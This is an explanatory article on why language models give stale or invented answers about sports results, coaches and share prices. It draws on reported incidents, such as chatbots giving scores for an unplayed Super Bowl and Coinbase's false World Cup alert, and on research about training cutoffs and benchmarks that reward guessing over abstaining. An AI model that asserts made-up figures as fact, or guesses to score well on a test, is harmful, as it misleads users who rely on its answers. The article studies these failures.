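# Confident wrong answers on time-sensitive facts: why language models give stale or invented figures on finance and sports, and how the errors are measured

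## What is a stale answer, and what is an invented one?

Large language models are the programs that write the text in chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Many of the questions people ask them are about time-sensitive facts, which can be checked but change, such as a share price, a team's latest result or the name of a club's coach. Some of the wrong answers are stale, meaning they were correct at an earlier date, such as the name of a coach who left two years ago. Others are invented, meaning they were never correct, and researchers call these confabulations or fabrications. The more familiar word, hallucination, means a plausible false statement given as fact, and most writers use it for both stale and invented answers.

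### Two reports of unplayed matches

The Kansas City Chiefs beat the San Francisco 49ers 25-22 in overtime in Super Bowl LVIII, the championship game of American football, on 11 February 2024. Before the game, a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the betting odds. Gemini replied that the 49ers had won 34-28, according to Hypertext, a technology site that described the user's screenshot. NESN's *Chat GPT Claims To Know Winner Of Chiefs-49ers Super Bowl LVIII Matchup* (2024) quotes the chatbot's claim that "the Super Bowl already happened!" and reports that it dated the game to the day before, 10 February. NESN credited the answer to ChatGPT, perhaps because the screenshot appeared in a Reddit forum named after that product.

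Fox Sports' *Super Bowl LVIII* (2024) lists the 49ers as two-point favourites, but Microsoft's Copilot described them as underdogs whose quarterback, Brock Purdy, had "rallied" them to an upset. MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl* gives Copilot's score as 24-21. It also reports that Gemini credited Patrick Mahomes, the Chiefs' quarterback, with running for 286 yards, an implausible total for a player whose main job is to throw the ball. MSPoweruser mentions that Google had said it was working on Gemini's errors, but neither outlet quotes Microsoft.

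A year earlier, the Associated Press had seen the same failure in a preview of Microsoft's new Bing, a chatbot with web search. Asked for the most important sports event of the past 24 hours, Bing described a Super Bowl that was still days away, with a 31-28 score, the lengths of individual throws and three songs from the half-time show (O'Brien, 2023, *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day*). These were early products, and their mistakes are weak evidence of how often current models err.

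The second case involves Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs a prediction market, where users trade contracts that pay out according to real events. On 5 July 2026, Trends, an AI news feature in Coinbase's app, reported that Norway had beaten Brazil 3-2 at the World Cup. The match had not started, and Coinbase's market page showed a weather delay. PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn’t Started* (2026), citing CNET, puts the audience at millions. OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, describes the alert as a push notification, so it would have reached people who had not asked a question. Some of them had bet on the result. Max Branzburg, Coinbase's head of consumer products, wrote on X that the company had fixed the error and updated its systems. He praised AI-driven trading insights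 and conceded that the feature still needed tuning. The post, as PYMNTS quotes it, does not give a cause for the error.

Norway then won 2-1, and Erling Haaland scored both goals. PYMNTS points out that the alert had the right winner and the right scorer, but that does not make it a good forecast. A forecast is a statement about an event that is still open, and it can carry a probability. PYMNTS contrasts the alert with the work of the sports-data firm Opta, whose 25,000 simulations gave Norway a 6.6% chance of winning the tournament as of 9 July. Chatbots can forecast too. AI Business' *Google’s New Gemini Advanced Predicts Super Bowl Winner* reports that Gemini Advanced gave a prediction when asked before the 2024 game, while ChatGPT and Claude declined. If that prediction had failed, it would have been a bad guess rather than a hallucination. The Coinbase alert and Gemini's 34-28 score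 were false when published, regardless of the later results, because they gave final scores for matches that had not finished.

### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. What the model can recall without looking anything up, such as the name of a football club's coach, is its stored knowledge (called "parametric knowledge" in papers). This knowledge is spread across the weights, so there is no table of coaches or scores that an engineer could open and update.

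A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Unless the developer trains the model further, its weights stay the same, and a later event can affect an answer only through the model's input. The user may mention the event, or the software around the model may perform retrieval, which means fetching web pages or database records and adding them to the input before the model answers. In 2023, O'Brien contrasted ChatGPT, which then worked from its training text, with the new Bing, which summarised the day's news. As Bing's imaginary Super Bowl suggests, retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer, and the fetched pages can themselves lead a model to a wrong one.

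A model can write about an event it has no information about. Suppose its training ended in 2023 and it is asked about the Super Bowl of February 2024. The training text contains many game reports that give a winner, a score, and a few statistics for the star players. Another report of that form is a likely continuation of the question, whether or not the game has been played. Once the model has written that the game "already happened", a date and a score naturally follow.

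The fluent tone has the same source as the answer's form, so it doesn't show that the model knows the fact. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a study of the internal states of six models, that outdated answers are as fluent and confident as correct ones. Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Hypertext reports that ChatGPT gave no answer to questions about the 2024 Super Bowl. The game was already over, so the refusal avoided a false score but left the user without the real one.

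### Facts with dates

To say precisely what makes an answer stale, it helps to treat a fact as a function of time, as Elbadry and colleagues do. A fact in their sense joins an entity to a relation: Paris Saint-Germain and "head coach", say. It comes with a timeline of holders *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, each with a start date and an end date. Write *a*(*t*) for the correct answer to a question about date *t*. Then

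*a*(*t*) = *h*ᵢ whenever startᵢ ≤ *t* < endᵢ.

The end date belongs to the next holder, so only one answer is correct on the day of a handover. A question in the present tense also has an implicit date. The correct answer to "Who coaches the club?" is *a*(*t*), where *t* is the day the question is asked, so it may be different a month later.

Some dates fall in no interval, such as those after a club has sacked one coach and before it hires another. Elbadry and colleagues leave such gaps out of their test. Similarly, a match has no correct score before kick-off, so the only right response is that the match has not taken place. Both incidents above were failures of this sort.

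Take an imaginary club. Adams coached it from July 2018 to June 2021, Brandt from July 2021 to June 2024, and Costa has coached it since. A user puts these questions to a model in December 2026:

| Question | Model's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches the club? | Costa | Correct | Costa's tenure includes the day of asking |
| Who coaches the club? | Brandt | Stale | Brandt was the coach until June 2024 |
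| Who coaches the club? | Dietrich | Invented | Dietrich never coached the club |
| Who coached the club in 2022? | Costa | Right value for the wrong date | Costa is the coach now, but Brandt was in 2022 |

Elbadry and colleagues report a real example of each from a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model whose training text ended in September 2022. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave a stale answer, naming Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave an invented answer, naming Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's timeline, instead of Jelavić. Bilić is the surname of a well-known Croatian coach, so an invented answer need not name an invented person. It is invented because the claim is not true at any date. The classification also depends on the accuracy of the timeline, which in this study comes from Wikidata, a public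 database. If Wikidata omitted a coach who served only briefly, a stale answer naming that coach would count as invented.

A stale answer can already be out of date at the training cutoff. Tuchel left Paris in December 2020, nearly two years before Llama 2's training text ended. Wolf, the model's answer for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, was still governor at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues put these two errors in separate classes, and they have another class for questions whose answer has not changed since the cutoff. For example, when asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the model named Toshiba, an earlier owner, instead of Sharp. All three answers are stale by the definition used here, but the Dynabook error cannot come from a change after the cutoff, because the correct answer did not change.

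Whether an answer is stale or invented also depends on the question. Sky Sports' *World Cup 2026* (2026) reported that Norway beat Senegal 3-2 on 22 June 2026, thirteen days before the Coinbase alert, with two goals from Haaland. Perhaps the Coinbase system attached that score to the wrong opponent, though this is a guess that nothing in Branzburg's post supports or contradicts. If so, the score came from a real match and would have been a stale answer to "What was Norway's latest result?" As a report of Norway against Brazil, it was still invented, because the definitions depend on whether the claim was ever true, not on how the model arrived at it.

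Share prices fit the same scheme but change much more often. Google's shares closed at $108 on Tuesday 7 February 2023 and stood at about $99 around midday on Wednesday, after Reuters reported a factual error by its chatbot, Bard, according to Fortune (2023). If someone had asked for the current price at that moment, $99 would have been correct and $108 would have been stale by less than a day. An answer of $5,000 would have been invented, because the shares had never traded at that price. If the question had been about Tuesday's close, $99 would have been the right value for the wrong date.

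Stale and invented answers are harder to tell apart for share prices than for coaches. When a model names a team's former coach, recall is the obvious explanation. But a share that has moved up and down for years has passed through most of the values in its range, so a price the model made up may well match a past one. Coincidence is therefore a serious possibility when a model gives a price that was once correct, unless it also gives the right date for that price.

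### Two senses of "confident"

People usually call these wrong answers confident. Sometimes they mean that the wording is assertive. "The 49ers won 34-28" has no "perhaps" in it, so a reader takes it as certain. In research papers, the word often refers to the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.

A model can word an answer confidently even when it assigns that answer a low probability. Suppose that after the words "The club's coach is" a model gives Brandt a probability of 0.95. It will very likely write Brandt, in a flat declarative sentence. Suppose instead that it gives Dietrich 0.12 and spreads the rest thinly over dozens of other names. Software that always takes the most likely token will write Dietrich in an equally flat sentence, and the user never sees the 0.12. In this example, the stale answer is confident in both wording and probability, and the invented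 one only in wording. In real models, an invented name can also receive a high probability.

A model's internal probability measures how likely a piece of text is to follow the text before it, which is different from how likely an answer is to be right. A model may be nearly certain to write "49ers" after "the Chiefs faced the San Francisco" because of English usage and team names, even if the Chiefs faced another team. The probability can also be too low. If "Luis Enrique", "Enrique" and "the Spaniard" are all natural ways to begin the same answer, they split that answer's probability between them.

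### Why the remedies differ

Newer information can correct a stale answer. The developer can train the model on recent text or alter the weights that produce the old name, or the software can retrieve a current page. Adding a date can also correct the answer without newer information. "In September 2022 the governor of Pennsylvania was Wolf" is true, and the date lets the reader judge whether the information is too old to use.

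Adding a date to an invented answer cannot make it correct. Retrieval may help if a record of the fact exists and the software finds it. If a match has not started, there is no score to find, so the model has to abstain or say that the match has not started. In Coinbase's case, the company's own page showed the weather delay, and checking the alert against that page could have stopped the alert.

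A fix for invented answers can miss stale ones. A model that has learned to decline when its internal probabilities are low will still name the old coach if it gives that name a probability of 0.95. Elbadry and colleagues raise a related problem with systems that search the web only when the model's output looks uncertain, since a model can be confidently wrong because its stored knowledge is out of date. Newer training data would give a model last season's results but wouldn't teach it to decline when asked for next week's.

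Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, nevertheless count both errors together, partly because a typical benchmark stores one reference answer per question and marks any answer that disagrees with it as wrong. It would mark both Tuchel and Bilić wrong without distinguishing between them. To tell them apart, a grader needs the whole timeline of coaches. Elbadry and colleagues report that earlier collections of time-based questions lack such timelines, and they built their own for 1,342 facts.

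Common terms blur the difference between stale and invented answers. Elbadry and colleagues note that existing classifications put both under "factual fabrication". The programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval a complaint that "hallucination", which once meant things made up out of nothing, now covers any mistake a model makes. Error counts can hide a similar difference in sources. The Columbia Journalism Review examined AI-written notes on Polymarket, another prediction market, and found more than a dozen citations of nonexistent Associated Press stories in the market on the 2028 US presidential election alone. A simple count of dead links would combine these with links to real articles that have since moved. Similarly, a model that gets 30% of benchmark questions about current coaches wrong might need newer data or might be making up names, and its developer can't tell which from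 the score alone.

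## Why do models repeat facts that are out of date?

The simplest cause is that the fact changed after the training cutoff. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for its four current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Norway beat Brazil on 5 July, so none of these models can have learned the result in training. If a club changed its coach in August, they can recall only the previous one.

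A model's training data is already out of date when the model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. The company plans to keep that model available until at least June 2027, when its stored knowledge will be about 17 months old. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have an earlier cutoff of August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* *Are LLMs Prescient?*, a 2025 paper that turns each day's news into test questions, reports that performance falls as a model's training data ages.

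### Answers older than the cutoff

The cutoff can't explain every stale answer: Llama 2 still named Tuchel, who had left Paris Saint-Germain well before its training text ended.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for such errors in OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. They chose 18 facts that change at intervals, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, the latest Nobel laureates and the US president, and worded each one in three ways. An answer counted as current if it was right in about 2023, when the training data ended, so later events could not count against the models.

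Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts. For 81%, they gave an answer that used to be correct, such as naming PyeongChang, the 2018 Winter Olympics host, instead of Beijing, the 2022 host. For the other 15%, they named someone or something that had never held the title.

The form of the prompts probably contributed to this. A base model had to continue sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". People have written true sentences like that after every Games, and the wording doesn't show which Games the writer meant, so an old host city is a reasonable continuation.

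The instruction-tuned versions, which had further training on example requests and replies, declined 54% of the questions. They gave the current answer to 25% and an invalid one to 5%, which leaves about 16% with a stale answer. When they did answer, they were current just over half the time. These models have only 1 billion and 7 billion weights, so their percentages are a poor guide to a large 2026 chatbot. But the results do show that a model can give stale answers about events well inside its training period.

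### Where the old text comes from

A training set that ends in 2023 contains text from many earlier years, and writers have had more time to mention older facts. For example, Brandt coached the imaginary club from July 2021 to June 2024, and Costa has coached it since. If websites publish 200 pages a month that name the club's current coach, then by the end of December 2024, when a model's training text ends, 7,200 pages name Brandt as coach and 1,200 name Costa. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in OLMo 2's pre-training data, which ran to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

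Training data covers the last months before a model's cutoff most thinly, because people go on writing about a season or a company's results for years, in match previews, profiles and annual reviews. A developer that gathers its data a few weeks after an event gets the first reports and little else.

Web crawls add to the imbalance. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that saves large parts of the web at intervals. A crawl made in 2023 also saves pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found versions going back to 2016 in such crawls. The makers of RedPajama, an open training set, deliberately included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the paper found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the set were versions from before 2023.

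Developers try to remove repeated text (deduplication), but their software misses many near-copies. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in the C4 training set that differed only in spacing. The RefinedWeb training set excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of Wikipedia articles came in from other sites. Each surviving copy of an old article gives the model another chance to learn outdated facts, such as a former coach's name.

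Deduplication can also remove copies that a developer wants. The Pile, a training dataset, included the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies, so older versions of Wikipedia from web crawls counted for more. A model trained on the deduplicated Pile matched an earlier version of Wikipedia than its counterpart trained on the full dataset. Anthropic lists deduplication among the methods it used on Sonnet 5.5's training data but doesn't describe it in detail, so outsiders can't tell how far the problems seen in 2024 persist in current models.

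### Finding the effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues call the date that a model's knowledge of a source best matches its effective cutoff. To find it, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that follow. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of each version's opening, discarded extreme values, averaged the rest by month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

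For three models trained on the Pile, the lowest month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. For the RedPajama model it was mid-2019, nearly four years before the date of the Wikipedia copy its makers had added. The method needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. It also measures how familiar a page's wording is to the model, and a model might score an old article as familiar but still give the new coach's name.

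van Adrichem and colleagues tried a different clue, verb tense. A base model will continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". They recorded the first year for which present and future forms together became more likely than past ones. Over 13 base models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, against 2.71 years for the perplexity method. I would not read this as a simple win for verb tense, because old pages affect the two measures differently.

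Pages written before 2022 don't say "In 2022 there was", so old pages in the training data don't make a model's cutoff look earlier when it is estimated from tense, as they do when it is estimated from perplexity. A model can therefore switch from past to future tense at roughly the right year and still favour old facts.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead used questions, which also work on models whose probabilities are not public. They drew some 8,400 candidate questions from about 80,000 news items with the help of a language model, then chose 1,713 by hand. Each asks about something nobody could reliably have known before the news reported it, such as the date of an actor's death. The questions cover January 2021 to October 2025, at about seven a week. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer, and its scores agreed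 well with those of two human annotators.

The researchers then ordered a model's scores by event date and used a changepoint algorithm to split them into segments with different averages. The algorithm adds a break only if the better fit outweighs a fixed penalty. A drop in the average marks a possible cutoff. The table combines results from the paper and the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. All six models date from 2025.

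| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Detected breaks | Cutoff stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | Not listed |
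| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 | Not listed |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is a poor way to find it. All four dates in the last column are earlier than the developer's date, by nearly three years for GPT-OSS-120B.

Several models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, with a large first stage and a smaller update later. But Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and Mistral Medium 3, from three other companies, also have their first break in the second half of February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same two weeks. The companies may have used the same public crawl, or the questions may get harder at that point.

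Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because the test prompt tells models to write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in its first segment and 47% in its second, so part of the drop in its score may come from more refusals rather than more wrong answers.

Claude Opus 4.5's monthly scores fall from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March, and reach zero for June, two months before its stated cutoff. This decline is consistent with thin coverage of recent months, though growing caution could produce a similar one. Gemini 3 Pro's scores drop much more sharply, from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January.

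CutoffBench, another public benchmark, uses sports and financial series, so it is closer to questions about scores and prices. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it marks each answer right or wrong and looks for a single threshold. That design would miss a two-step decline in a model's knowledge.

### When a model holds both answers

Sometimes the newer fact is in the weights and the model gives the older one anyway. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. Their definition has two conditions:

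*P*(old | question) > *P*(new | question)

*P*(new | question with a date) ≫ *P*(old | question with a date)

So the older name wins when the question has no date, and the newer one wins clearly when it has.

The study tested four small base models on 8,746 Wikidata records of one office-holder replacing another, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. The analysis of each model included only the handovers where the model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. The threshold was low, an average probability of about 5% per token, but the models met it for only 28% to 66% of the handovers. Of those, 4.1% to 10.3% met the definition of a conflict.

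The older name scored higher in 53% to 54% of all handovers, so the confirmed conflicts are a small share of those cases. Hossain and colleagues also warn that their rates don't estimate how often users meet the problem. They compared the scores of two given names, and when they let the base models write freely, the output often contained no name.

By the study's definition, a conflict disappears when the question begins with "As of" and a suitable date. A shorter prefix, such as "In 2023:", restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, while an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. The instruction's lower success rate fits the problem with undated text, because writers in every year have called their own facts current.

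Hossain and colleagues suggest that models favor older names because those names appear more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff, also had many for handovers from 2022 to 2024. Both patterns would be expected if a new name takes a few years to appear in as much text as the old one, but the models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

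Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found a much stronger preference for outdated facts in current chatbots. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of old addresses. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found 20 that knew of the reform, meaning they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question asked only which province an old address was in, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 52% of the time. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, six models reached 100%.

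The old addresses in this test name districts that no longer exist, so an answer based on the old map might be reasonable. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards under their new names. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, which suggests that the original wording had caused their outdated answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The effect may differ in size for sport, because a province usually keeps its borders for much longer than a club keeps its coach, so more old text gives the old borders.

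### What a model knows about today's date

A language model can only guess the current date from its training if its input doesn't include it. When asked for the current year, the tuned OLMo 2 models answered 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced that answer to the example replies used in tuning. When they added 200 to every year in those examples and tuned the model again, it answered 2223.

The software around a chatbot often puts the date in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's text. Phan and Nguyen note that the standard templates for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert it automatically. They reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller, and it gave the right date in all seven of their checks, although they had not supplied it.

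A model can repeat the date it has been given and still answer as if it were earlier. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 with the year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years in that prompt. When asked for the year, the model gave the prompt's year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases.

Models can repeat outdated facts even when given the current date. Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompts of 12 models that had information about the Vietnamese reform, with reasoning switched off so that the models answered directly. Ten of them still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the questions. Putting an "as of" date in the question worked better, and with reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These comparisons used 80 questions and single runs, and the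 researchers added them after seeing their main results. They suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as today's date, but a date in the question as the time the question is about.

Offering the model a tool that returns the date helped little. Without reasoning, five of six models never called it.

Getting a model to answer as of an earlier date is also difficult. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. With a 2022 cutoff, for example, the model should name Joe Biden as US president. According to Phan and Nguyen, such prompts suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases in models without reasoning.

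Adding a date to a question can also make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. As a control, Phan and Nguyen used Vietnamese wards that stayed in the same province after the reform. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on the control wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points.

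## Why do models invent a figure instead of saying they do not know?

A model can name a club's former coach because it learned from old text, but an invented answer has no such source. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

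In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented answers partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They show that a model that fits its training text well can be expected to generate some false statements even if every statement in that text is true. They also argue that benchmarks then reward models for guessing rather than admitting they do not know.

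### Writing is at least as hard as checking

A language model can take a test in which it marks statements about birthdays, half of them true and half false, as valid or invalid. It assigns a probability to every text, so it can accept statements whose probability is above some threshold and reject the rest. A model that fitted its training text well and wrote only true statements would give true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, so it would do well on the test. If nobody could do well on the test, a well-fitted model must therefore write some false statements.

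Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound, which uses these quantities:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in them.
- *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- *q* is the model's own distribution, and err = *q*(*E*) is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
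- *m* is the share of test items that the model misclassifies. Half the items come from *p* and half are errors picked evenly from *E*. The model accepts a text *x* if *q*(*x*) > 1/|*E*|.
- δ = |*q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of texts the model accepts. It measures how far the model's total probability for those texts differs from their share of the training distribution.

The bound is

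err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model therefore writes accepted errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

Now let *R* be the set of rejected texts. The valid texts in *R* make up *p*(*R*)/2 of the test. The model writes a text in *R* with probability at least *p*(*R*) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this probability, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. Errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

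The bound can be very tight, as an example with birthdays shows. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It misclassifies the whole valid half of the test, so *m* is 1/2, and δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

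The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the average of −log *q*(*x*) over the training text. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower this average, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares only two totals at a single threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

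A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to questions and count "I don't know" as a valid reply. Suppose 90% of the birthday questions in the training text are followed by an answer and the other 10% by "I don't know". A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that reply a probability of 1 instead of 0.1, so its miscalibration, δ, is 0.9. The lower bound on its error rate then falls below zero, which is consistent with it making no errors. Pretraining would never produce this model, because it gives no probability to 90% of the replies in the training text.

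### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data itself. They build on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not cover questions or abstention. A singleton is a question that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer. If there are *N* training examples, the singleton rate is

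sr = (number of singletons) / *N*.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of all other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

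For example, suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, each giving one person's birthday, in which 20 million people appear once and another 4 million appear 20 times each. The singleton rate is a share of examples, so it is 20%, even though people who appear once make up 83% of everyone mentioned. With 364 wrong dates, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points. A calibrated base model must therefore get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues omit these small terms in their rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% wrong.

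The third term shrinks slowly. With 1 million examples, it would subtract almost 12 percentage points, leaving a floor below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the floor by much.

The singleton rate relies on an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If an example removed at random from the training data was a singleton, nothing about that person remains, so the example is now like a new question about someone missing from the data. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often a new question will be about a missing person. The errors in the theorem come from questions about these missing people rather than about the singletons, whose birthdays the model may well have memorised.

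In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with national capitals. Capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, is about zero. The lower bound on errors is therefore also about zero, and models in fact make few. The paper gives dates in obituaries and details in town meeting notes as examples of likely singletons.

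A small company's quarterly revenue is probably like a detail found only in a person's obituary, because it may appear in just one filing. News reports, analysts' notes and the next year's accounts repeat a large company's revenue. Similarly, a single match report may be the only text that names the scorer in a lower-league game.

Neither example fits the theorem's assumptions exactly. A model that has seen last year's revenue can roughly estimate this year's, so its invented figure may be close to the truth. There may be only 20 plausible scorers, and strikers score more often than defenders, so a guess will sometimes be right. With 19 wrong names, the second term subtracts more than 10 points.

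The theorem doesn't cover events after the training cutoff. Its proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, concerns new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and next season's results are not. A model without search will presumably be wrong most of the time if it gives a score for a later match, but the theorem doesn't quantify how often. Questions about a later season also often name the year, and a model can learn to decline on that basis.

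### Why numbers are easy to invent

All three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were real calendar dates in the day-month format the question asked for. The model had learned the format from many other dates, but those dates contained no information about his birthday. Similarly, a model can learn that share prices usually have two decimals and football scores usually consist of two small integers without knowing a particular price or score. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the general point with spelling, which follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word even if it gets many birthdays wrong.

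For example, a model might write "Revenue for the quarter was £4.37 million" about a British company. The pound sign follows from the country and "million" from the company's size. Last year's accounts might suggest the 4. Nothing in the earlier text determines the 3 and the 7, but the sentence needs two more digits, and the model will supply them. Only one of the 900 possible figures from £1.00 million to £9.99 million is correct, so a value chosen this way is very likely to be wrong.

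Readers can't see the error in an invented figure. A misspelt company name looks odd, but £4.73 million looks as plausible as £4.37 million. Readers can sometimes spot an invented name. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. Claude said it was the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", traded on the New York Stock Exchange. That sounds like the name of a fund, but its initials aren't PGGB.

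Models sometimes give wrong numbers even when the question doesn't depend on a rare fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it said two or three in each of ten trials. The word is in the question, but the model receives it as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. Written reasoning could also help a model calculate a company's growth from two revenue figures, but it couldn't produce a revenue figure that the model has never seen.

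### Does the argument apply to chatbots?

Further training after pretraining often makes chatbots less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. When δ, the measure of miscalibration, is large, the bound no longer guarantees a minimum error rate.

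Kalai and colleagues accept this but reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and said "I don't know" to everything else. In the *Nature* version, they add that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The theorem explains how models come to guess, but it doesn't show that a given chatbot must keep guessing.

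*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), from a different branch of theory, notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input. The interesting problem is how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer without error. A sports chatbot that said "I don't know" to every question about a lower league would not invent scorers there, but it would also withhold the names it had memorised correctly.

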